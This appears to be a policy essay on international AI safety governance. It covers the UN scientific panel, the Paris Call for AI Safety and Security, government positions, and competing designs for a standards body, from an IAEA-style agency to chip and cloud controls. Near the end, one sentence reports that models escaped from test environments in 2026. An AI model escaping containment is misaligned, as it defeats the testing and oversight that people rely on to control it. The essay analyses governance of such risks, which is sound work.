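The General Assembly created two AI forums by consensus in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is where governments and others discuss that evidence. It first met in Geneva in July 2026 and is due to meet next in New York in 2027. Both forums exclude military uses of AI.

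The consensus ended in February 2026, when the Assembly approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. China and most of America's allies voted in favour. The panel still has two American members, because its members do not represent their governments.

This vote is the clearest public test of American opposition because the panel can only write reports. Its summaries must be useful to policymakers without telling them what to do, and it cannot demand information from companies. Since the United States voted against a body this weak, it is very unlikely to accept one that verifies compliance, at least under the UN. The ITU's consensus on AI in Doha nine months later does little to change that, because it required little.

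The panel may still help a future standards body. If its experts, who come from many countries, agreed on which tests are reliable, a government would find it harder to dismiss those tests as a rival's invention. JECFA gives Codex this kind of expert advice, although it did not persuade the EU to accept hormone-treated beef.

### The Paris call

At the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, leaders discussed AI but did not agree on a joint declaration. President Macron said several democratic powers would start building a platform for common AI standards, according to Newswav's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards*. On 9 November he convened about 50 people, in Paris and by video, and the meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

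Six governments signed the Paris Call: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. All of them except France had already signed the September call. The ten companies that signed are OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). None of them is Chinese. Google and Meta did not sign, though both had joined the White House accord.

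The Paris text is more specific than the September one about how governments and companies would cooperate. In Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by technical standards that keep up with the models' abilities. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes the main commitments:

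- Evaluators will build on the testing network's work and concentrate on cyberattacks, on nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical risks, and on loss of control. The signatories will publish results that are not sensitive, in a standard format, in one public repository.
- The signatories will strengthen early warnings and reports of serious incidents, and study a dedicated international mechanism for this. Governments plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers.
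- Developers will disclose their models' known abilities, limits and risks, help qualified independent experts to evaluate them, and make sure they can interrupt a model's operation. Governments will clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

The repository could be the most practical of these. If every entry had to state the harness and the scoring rule, readers would be less likely to mistake a change of method for a change in the model, as happened with GPT-6 Astra. The repository's value will depend on who decides which results are sensitive, because a company would usually prefer to withhold bad ones.

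The French presidency's communiqué gave no timetable and no sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The Canadian technology site BetaKit also found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the call lacks means of enforcement. The call also sets no shared limits on risk. Governments have postponed setting such limits before. They had planned to define thresholds for international action at the Paris summit of February 2025, but TVC News reports that the summit "went the other way".

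Six governments signed, so Macron overstated the result when he claimed to have secured commitments "from everyone" on evaluation, alerts and accountability, in a message quoted by NDTV (2026). Bessent and the leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part, but their governments did not sign. Companies can make up for some of this. OpenAI and Anthropic accepted outside evaluation in Paris even though their own government did not sign. However, no signatory government could stop them from withdrawing.

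### Britain, Japan and India

Britain signed neither call, but it does more than most signatories to develop common tests. It coordinates the testing network, and its AI Security Institute examines frontier models with the developers' consent. Britain also refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration in February 2025. A spokesperson for Keir Starmer, then prime minister, said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

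His successor, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global agreement on AI when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. At Macron's meeting he offered the institute's expertise and said he would put AI at the forefront of the G20's discussions. The British government links cooperation on risk to AI's possible benefits, such as treatments for cancer and dementia. This may make the subject easier to discuss with countries that worry about being held back.

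The G20's great advantage over the two calls is that the United States, China, India and Japan are all members. But it works by consensus, its declarations are non-binding, and it has no permanent secretariat. Britain could use its 2027 presidency to get a common statement or a mandate for later talks, but another institution would have to carry on the work afterwards to turn either into regular testing.

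Japan supports cooperation through the G7's Hiroshima process, which began in 2023 and produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In an April 2026 agreement, Japan and France called for closer work on the safety and security risks of AI models, and Macron welcomed Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's wish to host an AI summit (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2026). After the November meeting in Paris, Takaichi asked for more exchanges between countries on assessing risk, but added that states could take different approaches to overseeing models. Her remarks are the closest Japan has come to explaining why it did not sign, and they suggest that it is more interested in comparable tests than in one set of rules.

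India's absence is harder to interpret. At the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for a global compact against the misuse of AI, based on human oversight, safety by design and transparency. His government hosted the next global AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. India had also signed the 2025 Paris declaration that Britain and the United States refused, so it is not opposed to international texts on AI in general. At home it has preferred guidelines to a new AI law, which may make it wary of mandatory tests. It may also want a larger part in writing any common rules than signing a text led by Finland and Norway would give it.

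### Where the positions overlap

The table covers official texts and leaders' public statements. A blank cell means there was no clear statement on that point; it does not indicate opposition. France has its own row because it signed only the Paris call.

| Government | Common tests | Incident sharing | Outside verification | New institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the September call | Yes, through coordinated standards | Yes | Yes, by independent evaluators | Would explore one |
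| France | Yes | Yes | Yes, by independent experts | Would study a mechanism for incidents |
| United States | Shares methods in the testing network | Yes, with China | Voluntary audits of companies | Rejects centralised control |
| China | Supports risk-based testing | Yes, with the United States | | Proposes its own, and supports UN talks |
| Britain | Yes, and coordinates the testing network | | By its own institute, with companies' consent | |
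| Japan | Wants more exchange on assessing risk | | | |
| India | | | | Proposes a global compact |

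## Which designs for an AI safety standards body fit the record?

Suppose a group of governments proposes a rule that an outside evaluator must test every frontier model before its release, but sets no pass mark. The United States and China, which have authority over most of the leading developers, both object. The rule would not be extreme, since some American companies already accept outside tests voluntarily, but whether it was adopted would depend on the kind of body that considered it.

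Researchers and officials have proposed five main designs. Judging by other fields, a club of countries with a large shared market would probably make the most progress on the testing rule, especially if it used methods from existing committees.

| Design | Who writes the standard | How members adopt it | Who checks | Cost of non-compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal UN body | Government delegates and experts | Consensus of all members | Governments report on themselves | Criticism |
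| Agency modelled on the IAEA | Agency staff and national experts | Vote of a governing board | The agency's inspectors, in countries that have agreed to inspection | Referral to the UN Security Council, and perhaps loss of chip imports |
| Jurisdictional certification | A new organisation, with national regulators | Vote of its board | The organisation checks governments, which check companies | Loss of trade with certified countries |
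| Club of willing states | The members | Agreement among the members | Members' regulators | Exclusion from members' markets |
| Links among existing bodies | Existing committees and AI institutes | Each body's own rule | Existing regulators and auditors | Whatever national law or customers impose |

### A universal UN body

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) argues for putting the UN at the centre. It argues that AI's risks cross borders, so national rules cannot contain them and no country can escape their effects. Most of the organisations that contributed to the report are Chinese, including Alibaba Cloud and Tencent. But one of its two leaders, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, also helped write the certification proposal by Trager and colleagues, so the two ideas are not backed by rival camps.

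If decisions required consensus, either the United States or China could block the testing rule on its own. The other members would probably settle for a text encouraging governments to consider outside tests. That text would cover every member on paper, but nobody could enforce it.

All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in 2021. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, report that fewer than a quarter of them had since worked with UNESCO on the tools for implementing it. China and Russia accepted its statement that nobody should use AI for mass surveillance, which was easy to do because the document is voluntary. Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, expect universal agreements on AI standards to go little further than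 this.

Supporters can reply that weak texts sometimes lead to stronger ones. Klein and Patrick suggest that a UN declaration on AI could play the same role as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, a non-binding 1948 text on which governments later built treaties. However, governments took 18 years to agree on the two main treaties and another ten to bring them into force.

Majority voting would help more. Countries that voted against a standard could still refuse to apply it, as the EU did with Codex limits. But after the sardines ruling, a country that required outside tests could cite the standard to defend itself in a trade dispute, even against countries that had opposed it. Under a consensus rule, those countries could block the standard and deny others that defence.

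### An IAEA for AI

In spring 2023 three of OpenAI's founders proposed an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for the most powerful AI systems, and the UN Secretary-General soon backed the idea. People who make this comparison often overlook the difference between the IAEA's safety standards and its inspections.

The IAEA's safety standards cover matters such as reactor design and protection from radiation. They bind the IAEA in its own work and governments in projects it assists. Otherwise they are advisory, and each government decides whether to put them into law. IAEA experts review a country's nuclear safety when its government invites them. After the Chernobyl disaster, governments negotiated a separate treaty, the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety. Its members review one another's reports, but the treaty provides no penalties.

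The inspections, which the IAEA calls safeguards, instead check that a country is not diverting nuclear material to weapons. They rest on an agreement between the IAEA and that country. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to sign such an agreement. The five nuclear powers the treaty recognises, including the United States and China, accept inspections only at facilities they volunteer.

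Belfield conflates safety rules with safeguards when he compares agreed methods for testing AI models with IAEA "safeguards for assessing nuclear safety". A requirement for outside testing before release is a safety rule, and nuclear safety rules are usually advisory. Making the requirement as binding as safeguards would take a separate agreement, and the countries with the most advanced nuclear technology have largely exempted themselves from safeguards.

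If an AI agency copied the IAEA, its board could adopt the testing rule by majority over the objections of the United States and China. The rule would be binding only on members that agreed to inspection and advisory for the rest. Inspectors might be able to examine developers in France and Canada but not the leading American and Chinese laboratories. If the agency reported a violation to the UN Security Council, either the United States or China could veto a response.

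The IAEA also gained its powers slowly. It began work in 1957, and its early safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. Its model agreement for wider inspections dates from the early 1970s. Roberts and colleagues argue that a shared fear of nuclear weapons made this possible and that governments have no comparable agreement about AI. They also doubt that a single agency could deal with a technology that affects so many fields.

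Belfield replies that the main governments already agree that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that tests would supply better evidence of the danger. He also argues that inspectors could monitor frontier AI, even though it is software, because training a model requires enormous data centres. Both replies have some force, but neither gives the United States or China a reason to admit inspectors. Belfield expects an early version of the agency to consist of American allies without China, partly because of fears of espionage. Companies might also resist inspections. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the treaty banning biological weapons because it feared losing trade secrets.

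### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would write minimum standards with national regulators, then certify countries that had put those standards into law and could enforce them. This design would avoid sending international inspectors into the leading laboratories. A small country without enough experts could ask the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf.

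In one version of the proposal, a certified country would require licences for training any model with more than 10²⁴ operations, for the companies doing the training, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers. The training threshold would have to rise, because OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 20 times that many operations to train, by Belfield's estimate.

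Certified countries would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified ones, and could also refuse to sell them chips. The most original part of the proposal is its stricter version, in which a country must write these restrictions into its own law to earn its certificate. Governments usually hesitate to punish a trading partner because each hopes that another will bear the cost. Under the stricter version, a government that wanted to spare the offender would have to change its own law and risk its certificate. Trager and colleagues admit that the arrangement could unravel if an important market left.

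The record of aviation and money-laundering controls supports linking certification to access. Trager and colleagues also cite a 2022 finding by Steven Hoffman and others that treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their aims.

The testing rule shows where the comparison fails. Its supporters could adopt it through the organisation's board, and it would then apply in every certified country. The United States and China, lacking such a law, would remain uncertified. Other countries would have to shut out most of the world's frontier models and, in principle, any car or medicine designed with them, though customs officers could not reliably identify those products. The FAA could downgrade Mexico with little harm to Americans, but a country that cut off the leading AI models would hurt its own companies and hospitals. A threat to do so would therefore be hard to believe,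 as it was with American banks under the Basel rules.

Certification by country would also exclude an American model that had passed an outside test, because its developer's government did not require the test. That could make the plan harder to defend under trade law. Trager and colleagues explain that judges at the World Trade Organization consider how important a restriction's aim is, how much the restriction contributes to it, how far it limits trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think restrictions based on international standards would probably pass. But the United States could argue that testing each model would achieve the same aim with much less harm to trade. Governments might instead rely on trade law's exceptions for national security.

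One solution would be to approve individual developers from uncertified countries, much as the EU has done with airlines. After banning all of Angola's airlines, the EU let the national carrier, TAAG, resume flights in 2009, at first only to Portugal, while the others stayed banned. Approving developers one by one would reward companies that took the test even if their governments opposed it. But it would also require the organisation, or its members, to inspect foreign companies, which the proposal was meant to avoid.

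Another objection is that governments could use the organisation to learn a rival's secrets. To write a good standard, its staff may need to know how the best models work. Trager and colleagues reply that national regulators would deal with the companies and could keep most secrets at home. Some standards, such as a test of whether a model gives instructions for a terrorist attack, also need little inside knowledge. When a standard depends on secrets, Trager and colleagues suggest copying the IAEA, which lets only a few staff, bound by confidentiality agreements, see national intelligence.

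Trager and colleagues also suggest that a government could recommend a standard without explaining the technical reasons for it, though they accept that this might persuade fewer people. ISO/IEC's rejection of the NSA's ciphers shows how other governments might respond.

To attract the leading countries, the organisation could reserve board seats for them, as the IAEA does for the members most advanced in nuclear technology. The United States and China would then have more reason to join, but they would also be better placed to weaken the testing rule.

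### A club of willing states

In a club, the governments that want the testing rule can adopt it in full, because those that object are not members. The rule would bind the members' own developers, such as Mistral if France joined and Cohere if Canada did. It would also apply to any foreign company that wanted to sell its model in a member country, and that country's regulators could fine the company or ban the model.

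Klein and Patrick offer FATF as the main precedent. The G7 founded it in 1989, and the International Monetary Fund and the UN Security Council later accepted its standards. Klein and Patrick suggest the G7 could set up a body to check how countries apply its code for AI developers, and treat any UN standard as a minimum to build on. However, FATF's founders controlled much of the world's financial system. A club without the United States and China would include few of the leading AI developers, so it would be more like the landmine treaty, which several of the most important military powers never joined.

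The club's main source of power would be its customers, but it would use that power poorly if it only required models to be tested before being sold to them. A foreign developer could still release an untested model at home, and criminals outside the club could use it against the club's customers. To prevent this, members could ban any model that its developer had released anywhere without a test.

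Suppose a model earns money at a steady rate for 26 weeks before a newer one replaces it, and an outside test delays its release by four weeks. If the developer waits for the result, it loses

4 ÷ 26 = 15%

of the model's worldwide revenue. If it refuses the test, it loses the club's share of that revenue. The developer is therefore better off taking the test if the club accounts for more than about 15% of its sales. The figure would be higher if rivals released their models during the delay and won customers permanently. It would be lower if the evaluator could work while the developer ran its own final checks.

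A ban on one untested model would also be easier to sustain than a ban on everything from an uncertified country. The club's businesses could switch to a competing model that had been tested, so the club would lose less by enforcing the ban. But if all the leading developers refused testing together, the club would lose a great deal.

The objectors could threaten tariffs, as the United States did over the shipping charge. A club that included the whole EU could resist more easily than a few small countries, because the EU negotiates on trade as one bloc and could impose tariffs in return.

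Klein and Patrick warn that a club could provoke imitation. China and Russia might promote different standards through BRICS or the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, to which both belong. Poorer countries might also see the club as another attempt by rich countries to impose their rules. Both dangers would be smaller if developing countries helped write the standard and any country that met published conditions could join. Open admission would also help the standard count as international under trade law.

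Trager and colleagues see a further advantage in starting with a small group of countries. Countries that share security interests trust one another with more information, and their ability to go ahead alone may persuade others to negotiate. Others did negotiate after two countries began the first Basel capital agreement, but those two controlled the markets that everyone else needed.

### Linking the bodies that already exist

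Klein and Patrick, like Roberts and colleagues, doubt that one new body could govern AI. Both groups describe the existing arrangements as a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with no single authority above them. Roberts and colleagues would strengthen it by having these institutions agree who does what, share information and settle conflicts with each other. They treat new institutions as secondary because each one could add to the confusion. Klein and Patrick are more open to creating new bodies where existing ones cannot do the job.

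In the worked case, supporters of outside testing would take different parts of the rule to different bodies. ISO and IEC could write a standard for how an evaluator should conduct the test. The United States and China could not block it by themselves, because if about 40 participating members voted and nobody else did, defeating the draft would take 11 votes against. The network of AI institutes could publish guidance sooner, although the United States is a member and might object.

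Neither text would require a developer to take the test. Companies could choose to follow the standard, and countries could make it binding by referring to it in their own laws, which their regulators would enforce. This is the least ambitious outcome legally, but it would give a club or the EU a ready-made method.

A regime complex makes it easy for everyone to leave the difficult work to someone else. Klein and Patrick acknowledge that it can produce gaps and duplication, and let governments take their proposals to whichever body suits them. They cite cyberspace as a warning that rivalry between major powers can badly divide such a system. Companies can also choose between forums, since several bodies write AI standards. Roberts and colleagues also saw separate Western and Chinese systems forming. For example, no Chinese company belonged to the Partnership on AI, which American technology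 companies helped to found.

Roberts and colleagues reply with the example of climate policy. After the 2009 Copenhagen conference failed to produce a strong global agreement, governments relied less on a single agreement and more on action by countries, cities and companies. An expert panel gave them a common body of evidence. Roberts and colleagues argue that this allowed progress in some places while talks stalled in others. They admit that governments and companies have broken climate pledges and that countries compete more fiercely over AI. The comparison is better evidence that cooperation can survive a failed negotiation than that it can control a dangerous product.

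Better links would still be useful. Roberts and colleagues suggest that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, could supply common measurements and compare national policies. A G20 mandate would make this more acceptable to countries outside the OECD, such as China. The G20 has already delegated some international tax work to the OECD. Klein and Patrick propose that countries report their AI rules to a central register, as WTO members report subsidies. A government would then have to state publicly whether it required outside tests.

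### Who controls the chips, cloud services and markets?

Several of these designs depend on withholding something that developers need. The most ambitious is Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, which would do for AI chips what the Non-Proliferation Treaty does for nuclear material. Its members would sell large quantities of the best chips only to countries that met the new AI agency's standards.

Chips are a promising target for restrictions because their supply chain is concentrated. Its most important companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Some steps in making an advanced chip have far fewer manufacturers than the goods that governments control for their possible use in nuclear weapons, which have between 6 and 59 each. A country cannot get around restrictions for long by stockpiling, because newer chips soon make its stock uncompetitive. Restrictions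 would also affect few ordinary buyers, since the most advanced AI chips are roughly one in 400,000 of all chips.

Belfield thinks a useful register of these chips could begin with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, which designs them; TSMC, which makes them; and Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Inspectors might then send a chip a coded signal and estimate its location from the delay in its response, which would be slightly too long if the chip had been smuggled.

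In the testing case, however, one of the objectors controls much of this supply chain. Taiwan and the Netherlands are very unlikely to withhold chips or chip-making tools from the United States, which supplies important designs and components and helps defend them. China already faces chip controls for other reasons, so threatening to impose them would add little pressure. An offer to relax them might persuade China to accept outside tests, but it would require American consent. Chip controls would therefore mainly put pressure on third countries, such as Gulf states that want to host large data centres. Belfield recognises that these countries might resent this, as many countries resent the division between nuclear powers and everyone else.

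Control of cloud services has the same limitation. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes plans for cloud companies to check their customers' identities, report very large training jobs and refuse service to developers that break the rules. Banks already make similar checks. But the largest cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are American, and Chinese developers can use Chinese providers. Other governments can regulate data centres on their own territory, though a developer could train its model elsewhere. Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it, so these controls would also do little once someone had stolen or published the model.

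The other countries' own leverage is access to their customers. The EU, for example, can ban AI systems that break its rules and fine companies that do business there. This works best on a company that charges for access to its model. If a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, a regulator can stop local companies from selling products based on it, but cannot easily stop individuals from using it.

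### Treaties with a trigger

Some researchers would try to overcome the objectors' resistance by making the duties conditional. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty whose main obligations apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Government AI institutes would choose the threshold and revise it. The institutes or other public bodies would examine each model above the threshold at intervals during its development, and auditors would check the developer's security and management. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, member governments would have to ensure that development paused.

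This goes well beyond the testing rule, because a bad result would have consequences. It may still be easier to accept if the threshold is far away, because a government gives up nothing today and other countries get some assurance that it will act later. If negotiators did not know which country's developer would reach the threshold first, they would also have a reason to make the rules fair to that country, but the United States and China already know that it would probably be one of them.

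Most of the thresholds in these proposals are low enough that the duties would apply to the leading developers from the first day. Scholefield and colleagues list figures from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, all below the 2 × 10²⁵ that Belfield gives for GPT-4. Some proposals add a higher threshold above which only a joint international laboratory could train a model, or one above which nobody could.

A threshold based on training computation would at least avoid the scoring disputes that come with a threshold based on dangerous abilities. Scholefield and colleagues cite Luca Righetti's point that failing a test of a dangerous ability suggests a model is safe in that respect, but passing does not prove it is dangerous. For example, a model may answer biology questions well and still be unable to help a novice make a weapon.

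The treaty would therefore need a rule for deciding when the duties begin. If the decision required consensus, the country whose developer had crossed the threshold could block it when it had the most to lose. Negotiators could instead adapt tacit acceptance, so that an expert finding would take effect unless a large majority of members rejected it.

Scholefield and colleagues say the treaty must include the United States and China to be effective. If both refused, the members could adopt it and apply it to their own developers, but could not make an American or Chinese company pause. Scholefield and colleagues also accept that governments might not act until AI has caused visible harm, so they recommend compulsory incident reporting. Models escaped from test environments in 2026, and the main responses, including the White House accord and the Paris Call, have been voluntary.

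### Are representative bodies too slow?

A broader criticism is that no body representing many governments can keep up with AI. ISO allows three years to develop a standard, and the UN's climate panel publishes its main assessments every six or seven years. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whose work Scholefield and colleagues cite, think computing thresholds may need revision every couple of months.

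Governments could instead rely more on private evaluators. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed "regulatory markets", in which governments license private regulators that compete to supervise companies. Competition might produce better tests sooner than a committee could, but it might also produce lenient ones, because developers would have reason to choose the least demanding regulator. Governments would still have to set the aims and withdraw licences from regulators that failed to meet them, and countries would need to agree on whose licences to trust.

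Governments can create an institution quickly when they want one. In September 1944 the United States invited other countries to a conference on aviation, and delegates from 52 governments finished the Chicago Convention by 7 December. Trager and colleagues use this example to support their plan to settle the structure of an AI organisation within six months of a summit. They acknowledge that many negotiations take much longer, especially when countries' interests diverge. In 1944 the delegates all wanted international flights to resume after the war, even though they disagreed about who should profit from them.

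The testing rule suits a slow body better than most AI standards do, because the duty to use an outside evaluator would not become outdated with each new model, even if the tests did. But if the United States and China objected to that duty, a faster procedure for updating the tests would not change their minds.
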